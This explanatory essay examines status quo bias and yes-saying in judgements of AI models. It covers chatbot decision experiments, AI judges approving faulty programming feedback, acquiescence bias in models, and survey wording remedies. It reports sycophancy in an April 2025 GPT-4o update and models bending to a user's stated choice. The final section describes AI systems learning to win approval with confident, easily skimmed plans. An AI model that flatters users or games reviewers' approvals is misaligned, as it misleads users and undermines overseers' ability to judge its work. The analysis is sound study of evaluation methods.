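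Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to justify preferring the status quo, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they claimed. The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down. A new AI model may be better at mathematics, slower, less talkative and more cautious all at once, and that combination has no opposite. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range.

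People may also favour the current model because they are attached to it. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a decorated mug or a chocolate bar as payment, and about 90% declined to exchange it for the other. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become fond of what they had, and that this need not be irrational. They set such feelings aside because they were asking which policy would be best overall. A user choosing a chatbot for herself has no reason to do so, and her fondness for the old model may be a good reason to keep it.

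### Decisions made with a chatbot

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had a chatbot present three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems in conversation. Each of the 1,100 participants faced one problem, about a safety budget, an investment or a college job. The chatbot either presented the two options neutrally or described the first or the second as the status quo. Before deciding, some participants answered easy questions about their tastes, while others had to compare and remember details such as the fees and ratings of several musicians.

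The table shows the choices after the easy conversation. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages. By convention, an h of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Option | Chosen when status quo | Chosen when neutral | Chosen when the other was status quo | Reported h | h from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
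| 60% of the budget for cars | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Moderate-risk investment | 74% | 73% | 22% | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| College A | 70% | 55% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Pilli and Nallur report a large status quo effect for the budget, a medium one for the job and none for the investment. The investment result contradicts the published counts, in which the share choosing the moderate-risk investment fell from 74% to 22% when the other investment became the status quo.

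The reported values match a different comparison, which sets how often people kept the first option when they had it against how often they kept the second when they had that one. For the investment, the rates were 74% and 78%, which gives an h of 0.09. The same calculation reproduces all six reported values, including the three for the harder conversation. This comparison can't measure status quo bias, because if everyone kept whatever they had, both rates would be 100% and h would be zero. If the counts are labelled correctly, the investment problem produced the largest bias of the three, and the effect for the job was small enough that chance might explain it.

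Pilli and Nallur expected a stronger bias after the harder conversation but found no evidence of one. The counts support that finding. The gap between the second and fourth columns fell from 37 to 32 percentage points for the budget and from 17 to 14 for the job, but rose from 52 to 59 for the investment.

Pilli and Nallur also tested whether language models could simulate the participants. Each model received a participant's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation up to the decision, and predicted the choice. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a precision of about 68%, meaning that about 68% of its predictions of a given choice were correct. Precision fell only slightly when they replaced the participants' replies with random text, so the models relied mostly on the problem rather than on what the participant had said.

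At the group level, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions showed a bias in the same problems as people reportedly did, but the size of the bias often differed. In the job problem after the easy conversation, the simulated effect was 2.78, compared with 0.46 for people. GPT-5 had a precision of zero with the simplest instructions. When Pilli and Nallur told the models to be highly susceptible to bias, the models showed it in every problem, including the investment problem, where the reported human effect was negligible.

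If the simulated effects were calculated the same way as the human ones, they have the same fault. GPT-4.1 could then have produced a value of 2.78 just by choosing College A almost every time, whichever college was the status quo. Developers therefore shouldn't use these simulations to estimate how biased real users would be.

The experiment also did not test approval of model updates. The chatbot presented the options, but no participant had to choose between old and new versions of it. At most, the results suggest that status quo bias affects decisions people make in conversation with a chatbot.

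### Two changes to ChatGPT

Users who tested OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o liked it, although some expert testers had doubts. Status quo bias would have favoured the old version, so it did not decide the result, but it may have made users like the new version less than they otherwise would have. However, if users didn't know they had a new version, its label could not have biased them.

The update's sycophancy better explains the favourable ratings, since people tend to like flattery. The case also shows that not every objection to a change is status quo bias. The expert testers who felt uneasy had noticed a real fault, though someone could easily have dismissed their unease as discomfort with something unfamiliar.

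In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer style, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

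The protests may reflect status quo bias, but they have several other possible explanations. The models differed in style as well as ability, so people could reasonably prefer the older one. Some users had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and lost the benefit of that work overnight. Others may have objected mainly to losing the choice. Everyone also knew which model was new, and satisfied users had little reason to protest, so the complaints don't show what most people thought.

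Showing a bias would require evidence that people who had started with GPT-5 would have objected in the same way to being moved to GPT-4o. A rough check, based on the Harvard insurance study, would compare how often longtime subscribers and similar people who joined after GPT-5 appeared chose the restored GPT-4o. If longtime subscribers chose it much more often, their history with it would probably be part of the reason, but the comparison couldn't distinguish bias from attachment or acquired skill.

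### Hiding which version is new

In a blind comparison, people choose without seeing the labels. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a series of televised taste tests from 1980 in which the brewer Schlitz served its own beer and Budweiser, in unmarked containers, to 100 people who regularly drank Budweiser. Between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. This suggests that their loyalty had little to do with taste. It doesn't show that half of them liked Schlitz better, because people who couldn't tell the beers apart would have produced the same result by guessing.

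In blind tests before Coca-Cola changed its recipe in the 1980s, people preferred the new taste by a large margin. Once both drinks were sold under their own names, the old recipe outsold the new one three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to status quo bias. But the new recipe was also sweeter, and a sweeter drink may be more pleasant for a few sips than for a whole can. Similarly, people may prefer a flattering AI answer in a single comparison but tire of the flattery after a month, so a blind test of single answers could favour the wrong model even if it removed all status quo bias.

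Even when the names are hidden, regular users may recognise their usual model by its tone or formatting and favour it for the same reasons they would if it were named. Researchers could ask them to guess which answer came from which model, and check whether the preference for the current model is weaker among those who guess wrong. If raters also have to approve or reject the change, researchers would need to vary both the wording of the question and which version is labelled as current, to separate a habit of saying yes from attachment to the current model.

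## Do AI judges say yes too often?

An AI judge can compare two versions of a model without favouring the old one, but it can still be biased towards yes or no. In one study, most AI judges approved more than three-quarters of the bad items, while other experiments have found language models leaning towards no. The direction depends on the model, the task and the wording, so there is no general rule that AI judges say yes too often.

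### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The strongest evidence of excessive approval comes from Jain and colleagues, who had 14 models judge one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, a corrected program and the feedback comments, which the prompt attributed to a teaching assistant. The judge had to list the student's mistakes and compare them with the corrections before marking each comment valid or invalid. The researchers could check these marks against human labels for all the comments from six of the models, almost 6,000 in total.

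Most judges approved over 96% of the valid comments, but they also typically approved more than 75% of the invalid ones. Some of the invalid comments suggested incorrect fixes, and others referred to code the student had not written.

Accuracy hides this failure because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that recognises 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), which is less than the 92.5% it would score by approving every comment unread.

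Accuracy can also rank judges in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. Its accuracy would be about 82%, but its approval rate was 37 percentage points higher for valid comments than for invalid ones, compared with 21 points for the judge with 91% accuracy.

A small gap matters most to a developer choosing between models. According to the human labels, 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's were valid. The 91% judge would approve about 93% of GPT-4's comments and 95% of Claude Opus 3's, so a nine-point difference in quality would look like two points.

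The judges may have missed mistakes rather than had a habit of approving. A judge that looks for a mistake and doesn't find it will also mark the comment valid, and mistakes in feedback on code can be hard to find. Asking the reverse question, whether each comment contained an error, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Jain and colleagues did not do this. Their prompt also named "valid" before "invalid", and its worked example began with a comment marked valid. Either could have encouraged approval. The newest judges tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

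### A veto and a correction

Using more judges helped only a little, because they tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were approved by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a veto, rejecting any comment that at least four judges called invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones.

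The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single judge underestimated Qwen Coder Plus's share by 17.6 percentage points, giving 75.2% when the human labels gave 92.8%. The majority vote was wrong by up to 14.8 points, largely because almost 10% of the judges' marks were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired most of these marks, the largest error fell to 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

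The veto's estimates were close partly because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. Out of every 100 comments, it wrongly rejected about four valid ones and wrongly approved about five invalid ones. That accuracy is good enough for estimating a model's average quality, but not for protecting students from bad advice. If a fifth of the comments were invalid and the judges' error rates stayed the same, the mistakes would no longer cancel out, and the veto would overestimate quality by about 10 points.

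Jain and colleagues got better estimates by modelling each judge's bias. They had 196 approval rates, one for each pairing of 14 judges with 14 models. The approval equation links each rate to the model's share of valid comments (q) and the judge's approval rates for valid and invalid ones (h and f). That leaves 42 unknowns, 14 each for q, h and f. They searched for the values that best reproduced the 196 rates while staying close to the human labels, where there were any.

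Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made the method about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over six tests, because using five of the six labelled models left only one for testing. Even the worst of the six beat the best vote. The labelled set contained about 5,000 comments, or about 1,000 for each model, which is small only compared with labelling everything. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, an assumption that may fail if a new model makes subtler mistakes.

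### Evidence of a lean towards no

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree, and instead reported a bias towards answering "no", whether "no" meant disagreeing or agreeing. Braun gave short legal texts to five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", while the yes-or-no version asked, "Is this clause valid?" In English, switching to the yes-or-no version raised the number of answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203%.

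The 203% figure is for Mistral Small, whose share of negative answers rose from a low 20% to 62%. Across the five models, the share rose by 15 to 41 percentage points, which is still large for a change of wording. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Braun also asked, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Here "no" means that the clause is valid. The models answered "no" between 8% and 47% of the time, and four of the five did so more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral question. Braun took this as evidence that models favour the word "no" itself.

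That comparison uses the wrong baseline, because "no" now means "valid". The "no" answers should be compared with the earlier "valid" answers, and all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". The table gives shares calculated from Braun's counts for English.

| Model | Chose the positive option when neutral | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
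| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% |

If a model answered consistently, its two yes shares would add up to 100%. They add up to about 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so by the usual survey test those four answered yes too often. All five were also more likely to reject the positive description of the text when they had to answer yes or no, whichever answer meant rejection, so a model can answer yes too often and still approve too little.

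Some of the extra rejections were correct. With the plain yes-or-no question, Mistral Small's correct rejections rose by 181% and its mistaken ones by 49%, so the neutral question had probably made it too accepting. "Yes" also came before "no" in the prompts, so a preference for the first option could explain the excess of yeses.

Lu, Zhang and Wang found a similar drop in approval in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They told five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, to answer as survey respondents with particular backgrounds. The models judged 210 statements on value questions such as whether abortion should be legal. When they answered on a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers counted as support, compared with 60.7% when they answered yes or no.

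The word "yes" can't explain the whole drop. Support was 65.7% when the models answered 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. Some of the difference may come from the cutoff for support. Lu and colleagues counted a rating of 6 as support, but someone with such a weak preference could reasonably answer no. People seem to shift in the opposite direction. In a survey in Honduras that Lu and colleagues cite, respondents were 13% more likely to say yes to a yes-or-no question than on a continuous scale.

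In a second experiment, on news headlines, the models seemed to prefer the word "no". They answered no 77% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive, and 59% of the time when asked whether it was negative. Part of this apparent preference may not be bias, because "no" is the correct answer to both questions when a headline is neutral.

### Separating content, word and position

A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" may favour the proposal, an affirmative reply to any question, the word "yes", or the answer that comes first in the prompt. These causes need different remedies. For example, changing the order of the answers doesn't correct a preference for the word "yes".

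Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) documented the inconsistency these preferences can cause. When they asked language models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, the models often said yes to both or no to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes the effect as far larger than people's sensitivity to such changes in wording, and investigates its causes. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run at different reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations.

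Each dilemma set an action that would do more good overall against a moral rule. Huang asked about the action with both "approve" and "oppose", and printed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. For each order, the excess of yeses is

E = (share of yes to "approve") + (share of yes to "oppose") − 1

A consistent model scores 0, one that always says yes scores 1, and one that always says no scores −1. If E₁ is the score with "yes" first and E₂ the score with "no" first, then

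pull of the word = (E₁ + E₂) / 2

pull of the position = (E₁ − E₂) / 2

A preference for the word "yes" raises both E₁ and E₂, so averaging them doesn't remove it. A preference for the first answer raises E₁ and lowers E₂, so it cancels out in the average but remains in the difference between the two scores.

These formulas can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a general habit of replying in the affirmative, because "yes" is itself affirmative. Huang therefore ran another version in which models answered with letters, such as A for yes and B for no. The prompts varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order. After the effects of these variations cancel out, any remaining imbalance is a preference for the affirmative reply, which Huang calls "verdict attachment". The table shows the main contrast, with reasoning switched off.

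| Model | E₁ ("yes" first) | Word | Position | Affirmative reply, using letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 said no to almost everything when "yes" was listed first. It had a strong preference for the word "no" and a weaker one for whichever answer was listed last, but almost no preference between affirmative and negative replies when letters replaced the words. Its refusals to approve are therefore weak evidence of its view of the actions. Some answers from both Claude models in the table were unusable, so the exact figures for those models are less certain.

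GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased with yes-or-no questions. When it answered with letters instead, it gave the affirmative reply about 71% of the time, although "approve" and "oppose" should have balanced out at 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, at +0.26 without reasoning and +0.32 with low reasoning.

The +0.42 depends on the wording. In another test, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", so that a yes favoured the action in one version and the moral rule in the other. Luna's preference for the affirmative reply fell to +0.13, and the margin of error included zero. Its yes-or-no answers may also have been balanced because a bias towards the word "no" offset its tendency to answer affirmatively. A developer who uses Luna only with yes-or-no questions has less reason to worry about the +0.42 than one who asks it to answer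 with letters.

More reasoning often reduced bias. It moved Sonnet 4.5's E₁ towards zero by 0.70 and reduced Luna's preference for the affirmative reply to +0.22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. But GPT-5.4 mini's E₁ rose from almost zero without reasoning to 0.19 at the low setting, then fell to 0.11 at the high setting. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

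The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model rated the two courses of action similarly, and they shrank where it rated one clearly higher. A test made up of obvious cases can therefore make a biased judge look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash had small overall biases, but it rated the two courses similarly on only three of the dilemmas.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and they never disagreed about what the decision was. The decisions also correlated well with the models' ratings, typically at 0.87. Free text may work less well for judging an AI answer, because a review that lists three strengths and two faults is harder to classify as a yes or a no.

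### Personality questions

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found biases in both directions across a larger group of models. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Some items were worded in reverse, so that "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" measure the same trait from opposite ends.

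Suppose a model answers 4 to both items on a scale from 1 to 5. Its answers average one point above the midpoint of 3, so its response bias is +1. Because the two answers are equal, they show neither an anxious nor a calm personality. A model that answers 4 and 2 has no response bias and leans towards anxiety.

People who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the reverse-worded kind, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, and five gave the same answer to every item.

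Those percentages are shares of the differences between respondents, so they don't mean that bias determined 81% to 90% of each answer. The models showed similar personalities, so bias accounted for most of the differences between them. Its share would be smaller if their personalities varied as much as people's do.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models did better. Their typical bias was about the same as a person's on two traits and about twice as large on two others. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce the bias, but choosing a bigger model does not reliably fix it.

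### Tag questions

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) is the widest test of recent models, covering 106 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Parikh asked about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models had to answer yes or no about each option. Some questions were neutral, and others were statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?"

| Neutral question | Yes when neutral | Yes with "right?" | Yes with "maybe?" |
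|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Luna and Willow can't both be the better choice, so a model that always picks one of them should say yes half the time. The average of 48% shows no general tendency to say yes too often. The 31% could come from a bias towards no or from models refusing to rank the two names, since Parikh couldn't tell a refusal from a no. The 71% could still be consistent, because both names may be good enough.

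Asking for confirmation with "right?" lowered agreement among newer models but not older ones. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", it raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, although neither change was statistically significant. It lowered agreement by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 19 each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters to test whether the words themselves caused the extra agreement. Much of it disappeared. For MythoMax, an older model, it fell from 32 points to 4, so the increase had come mostly from a habit of answering "yes". The newer models' resistance to "right?" remained.

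Newer models that resist "right?" can still be swayed by what the user wants. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more when the user had already decided. Parikh's results suggest that these models react to particular wording. A developer who tests only that wording could wrongly conclude that a model is no longer swayed by the user's wishes.

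### Using models in place of human raters

In surveys, acquiescence usually pushes people's answers towards yes. Among language models, the bias varies in both direction and size, so no standard discount can make their approval rates comparable with people's. In Braun's study, GPT-4o accepted the positive description of the English texts 63% of the time with the neutral question and 37% of the time with the plain yes-or-no question. If a developer changed the wording between two tests, the model under review could seem to improve or decline by 26 percentage points without having changed. Replacing the judge with a newer version could have a similar effect.

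Language models are also a poor way to test a questionnaire before giving it to people. When they had to answer yes or no, the simulated respondents in Lu and colleagues' study supported fewer statements, whereas the people in Honduras said yes more often. A researcher who relied on the simulation would correct the questionnaire in the wrong direction.

An AI judge is more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how good each one is. If it approves good outputs more often than bad ones, and is equally lenient towards every model, the better model will tend to be approved more often. The difference may be small, as with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, so the test needs many items. Screening individual outputs is harder. The programming judges could help to compare models and still approve most of the comments that a student should never see.

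A developer who wants to know what users prefer needs to do more than check the judge against correct answers. A judge that identifies factual errors accurately may still be bad at predicting whether users find an answer helpful. The developer also needs real users to answer the same question about some of the same outputs, to measure how closely the judge's approvals match theirs.

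## Can better wording make a yes mean approval?

Better wording can prevent some unwarranted yeses, but no version of the question has worked everywhere. Most of the evidence comes from valuation surveys, where economists can compare people's answers with what they do when they actually have to pay. For AI outputs, the only wording change that has been tested directly appears to be asking people to think about a specific question before they approve.

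A lower approval rate doesn't show that a new wording works. Suppose again that 85% of items are good and a reviewer approves all of those and 80% of the bad ones. If a sterner question makes the reviewer refuse a fifth of the items they would have approved, good and bad alike, the approval rate falls from 97% to 78%. The reviewer now approves 80% of good items and 64% of bad ones, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16, and the approval rate depends less on quality than before. A useful remedy has to remove a larger share of the mistaken approvals than of the correct ones.

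### Supporting a cause without accepting the price

Someone who wants to save a lake, but not for $100, can't say so in answer to an ordinary yes-or-no question. Saying no can feel like voting against the lake. In an Australian survey about maintaining a salt lake, raising the price from $20 to $100 lowered acceptance only from 67% to 57%.

Blamey, Bennett and Morrison (1999), in *Yea-Saying in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, proposed a "dissonance-minimising" format to relieve the discomfort of refusing to pay for a programme one supports. It lets people express support without agreeing to pay. The answers might be "I support the programme and would pay $100", "I support the programme, but not at $100" and "I oppose the programme", with only the first counted as a yes.

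Blamey and colleagues compared this format with the ordinary question and with graded answers, which let people express degrees of yes and no. They called the results for their own format "encouraging". However, *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation* lists yes shares of 17% to 69% at the highest bid in their study, so in at least one version most people still said yes at the top price. In a later experiment on environmental values, a wider choice of answers had no effect, but giving people more time to think tended to lower the amounts they would pay.

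*A New Psychological Approach to Dichotomous Choice CVM* (Cook, 1999) tested a similar format on the restoration of open-pit gold mines in Victoria, Australia. Randomly chosen households were asked whether they would pay a set price between $2 and $50 to restore either one mine or 21. Half got the ordinary question. The others first said whether they supported the project in principle, then chose from a list of reasons for paying or not paying, with the yes and no answers clearly separated.

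| Project and price | Yes to the ordinary question | Yes in the dissonance-minimising format |
|---|---|---|
| One mine, $2 or $5 | 56% | 60% |
| One mine, $20 or $50 | 30% | 23% |
| 21 mines, $2 or $5 | 74% | 68% |
| 21 mines, $20 or $50 | 51% | 36% |

The new format drew fewer yeses at high prices, where yea-saying should distort the results most. But the overall difference between the formats was not statistically significant for either project. Each percentage is based on roughly 75 valid answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points.

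The effect on the estimated value was larger. For 21 mines, the average was $66 with the ordinary question and $32 with the new format. When Cook cut the curves off at the highest bid, the averages were $31 and $24, so most of the difference came from estimates for prices that no respondent had been shown. For one mine, the averages with the same cutoff were almost equal, at $17 and $18. Cook could not choose between the formats and averaged their results.

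About 20% of people who got the new format opposed the project in principle, and none of them agreed to pay. Cook suspected that some opponents who got the ordinary question had said yes to a small sum, particularly for 21 mines. That is possible, but nobody asked that group whether they supported the project. The first question may also have changed the second answer, because someone who had just opposed the project would look inconsistent if they then agreed to pay for it.

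The new format may also have a drawback. Answers to the ordinary question varied with the size of the project at every price, while answers in the new format seemed to vary with size only at $10 or more, and then weakly. Economists usually take sensitivity to size as a sign that people are valuing the project and not just supporting a cause. But Cook argued that yea-saying could produce the same sensitivity if a larger project makes people feel more pressure to agree.

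A comparison with real votes gives stronger support. Morrison and Brown (2009), in *Testing the effectiveness of certainty scales, cheap talk, and dissonance-minimization*, divided more than 600 people between an actual referendum and three hypothetical ones, each with a different remedy. Dissonance minimisation and a scale of how certain people were of their answers came closest to the actual vote.

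### Counting only confident yeses

With a certainty follow-up, the original question stays the same, and people who say yes then rate how sure they are, for example from 1 to 10. Researchers recode the unsure yeses as noes. Champ and colleagues helped establish the method in 1997 by comparing stated intentions with actual payments. People who say they are definitely sure they would pay are more likely to do so.

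Researchers then have to decide how sure someone must be for a yes to count as approval, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes, with the following invented ratings.

| Count a yes only if certainty is at least | Yes share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no recoding) | 60% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 8 | 35% |
| 10 | 20% |

If 35% of people would pay in a real vote, the right certainty cutoff is 8. But researchers can know this only by holding a real vote, which makes the survey mostly unnecessary. A cutoff borrowed from another study may not fit, because people could be surer about a familiar good or use the scale differently. Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, found that allowing for certainty reduced the estimated value of higher education to between a quarter and a third of the original figure. Without real payments for comparison, researchers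 can't tell whether a reduction that large corrects the estimate or overcorrects it.

The same qualification applies to Morrison and Brown's result, since certainty scales did well only "when properly calibrated". A cutoff chosen to fit a known vote will usually look accurate for that vote.

A cutoff that gives the right total can still misclassify individuals. In the example, seven of the 35 confident people might never pay, while seven of the hesitant ones would.

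Recoding would help with AI answers if reviewers were less sure of their false approvals than of their correct ones. Someone who approves a long legal summary without understanding it may well admit to being unsure, but someone who believes a fluent, invented quotation may rate their certainty at 10. Raters in an experiment described earlier found fewer factual errors in assertive answers, so a high cutoff could keep approvals of the most persuasive mistakes and discard cautious approvals of good work.

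### Warning people before they answer

Economists use a warning about overstatement to reduce hypothetical bias. They call it "cheap talk" because it has no direct effect on what anyone pays. Cummings and Taylor popularized the method in a 1999 article.

Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, report an earlier set of these experiments. Groups of people, many of them students, voted on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. Some votes were real, so everyone paid if more than half said yes, and others were hypothetical, so nobody paid. Some groups heard a script of about two pages just before a hypothetical vote. It explained that people say yes more often when no money is at stake, discussed why, mentioned other uses for the money, and asked the group to vote as if they would really have to pay.

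| Cause | Yes, hypothetical | Yes, hypothetical with script | Yes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying land for conservation in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Water-safety guides for households in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Protecting rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| A walking and cycling path in Atlanta | 21.6% | not tested | 24.5% |

The script brought hypothetical votes close to real ones for all three causes. It also told people the exact results of earlier votes on the same cause, so they might have copied the real votes. When Cummings and Osborne removed those figures from the Albuquerque script, the yes share was 33.9%, almost the same as before.

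Their conclusion that the script eliminates the bias goes further than the evidence. Only the Georgia result met the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, although the other two came close. The remaining five-point gap for Albuquerque had a margin of error of about 12 points either way. They also didn't try the script on the Atlanta path, because hypothetical and real votes already agreed there. Doing so would have tested whether a warning makes people say no even when they weren't exaggerating.

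Later attempts had mixed results. Poe and colleagues found in 2002 that a shorter script did not remove the bias. Some experiments suggested that short scripts could make it worse. Aadland and Caplan found in 2003 that cheap talk was ineffective overall but worked for certain groups, and several other studies found that its effect depended on the price. *A Bayesian Examination of Information and Uncertainty* offers anchoring as one explanation. Anchoring biases the measured effect of cheap talk upwards at high prices and downwards at low ones, so studies that use different prices can disagree even if the script works equally well in each.

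A warning that takes five minutes to read aloud is practical at the start of a paid rating session, but not every time a user sees a thumbs-up button. A one-sentence warning would fit there, but short warnings have the weakest record. A warning that AI answers often contain errors could also lead raters to reject good answers, so developers would need to check how often raters approve both good and bad ones.

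### Telling people that their answer counts

A consequence statement tells people what effect their answers will have, such as "The council will use this survey to decide whether to build the path." People who believe it have a reason to consider whether they want the path at that price, whereas cheap talk is only a request to pretend that their answers have an effect.

People may also answer more carefully if they expect to have to act on their answers later. *Cognitive dissonance as a means of reducing hypothetical bias* reports that people stated significantly lower values after researchers told them that a study with real payments for similar goods would follow. The paper attributes this to people's dislike of taking inconsistent positions. But a lower value is more accurate only if the original was too high, and people who expect to be charged may also understate what they would pay.

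*Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* compared survey choices with later votes in a binding referendum on the same question, and found no evidence of hypothetical bias. Respondents may have taken the survey seriously because the issue was real, so the match between survey and vote can't show how much a consequence statement contributed.

Taking part in a real vote can have a similar effect. Cummings and Osborne had some groups vote hypothetically on one cause, then for real on the same cause, and then hypothetically on another. In the last vote, 28.2% supported the Georgia land purchase and 22.4% the Albuquerque guides. Neither figure differed significantly from the real votes, although the Albuquerque figure was seven points lower.

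Telling people that their AI ratings will affect a decision works only if the statement is both true and believable. A company can honestly tell 50 expert testers that their votes will decide whether it releases a model, but one of millions of users has little reason to think that a single rating matters. People may also answer strategically when their ratings have real consequences. For example, a user who wants an old model back might reject good answers from its replacement. Consequences alone don't guarantee attention either, since people still click through permission prompts that take effect immediately.

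### Asking about the quality itself

The question "Do you agree that this answer is accurate?" invites people to agree. What survey researchers call an item-specific question, such as "How accurate is this answer?" with choices from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate", asks for the same judgement without offering a statement to agree with. In 2010, Saris and colleagues recommended replacing agree-or-disagree scales with item-specific questions, which produce better data.

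A polite rater can still choose the top of the scale, and an inattentive one can still choose whatever comes first. The rater judges how accurate an answer is, and the developer then has to decide whether "mostly accurate" is good enough. That threshold should probably be higher for a drug dose than for a film recommendation. If the developer sets it before seeing the ratings, they can't choose one that makes the product look good.

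Several item-specific questions can show why people reject an answer, but averaging the scores can hide the reason. An answer that scores 5 out of 5 for clarity, politeness and relevance but 1 for accuracy has an average of 4. A team that wants to know whether people would accept the answer should also ask them that directly.

Forced choice also removes the yes, by having a rater choose between two descriptions of one answer, such as "I could use this as it is" and "I would have to correct this first". The result still shows whether the rater finds the answer acceptable. But the descriptions have to cover the realistic possibilities. A rater who thinks the answer is beyond repair would have to pick the second, which makes the answer sound better than the rater thinks it is.

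Asking raters to choose between two AI answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Suppose one chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and another recommends twice the safe dose. Informed raters might prefer the second answer 95% of the time, although nobody should follow either. If both answers were excellent but one was slightly clearer, it could also win 95% of comparisons. Adding "neither is acceptable" as a third option provides some of the missing information. Developers could also include a reference answer that experts consider barely acceptable. An answer that usually beats it is probably good enough, provided raters judge quality as the experts do.

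### Giving reasons before approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. The remedies they propose include asking reviewers "reasoning probes" at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or "what evidence would change your mind?", and having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it can't anchor them.

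A reviewer who has to name an assumption can't answer by pressing Enter, and may discover that they have no basis for approving. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat tired reviewers' approvals as evidence of success in training, AI systems may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that get more such approvals. Better-considered approvals would weaken that incentive.

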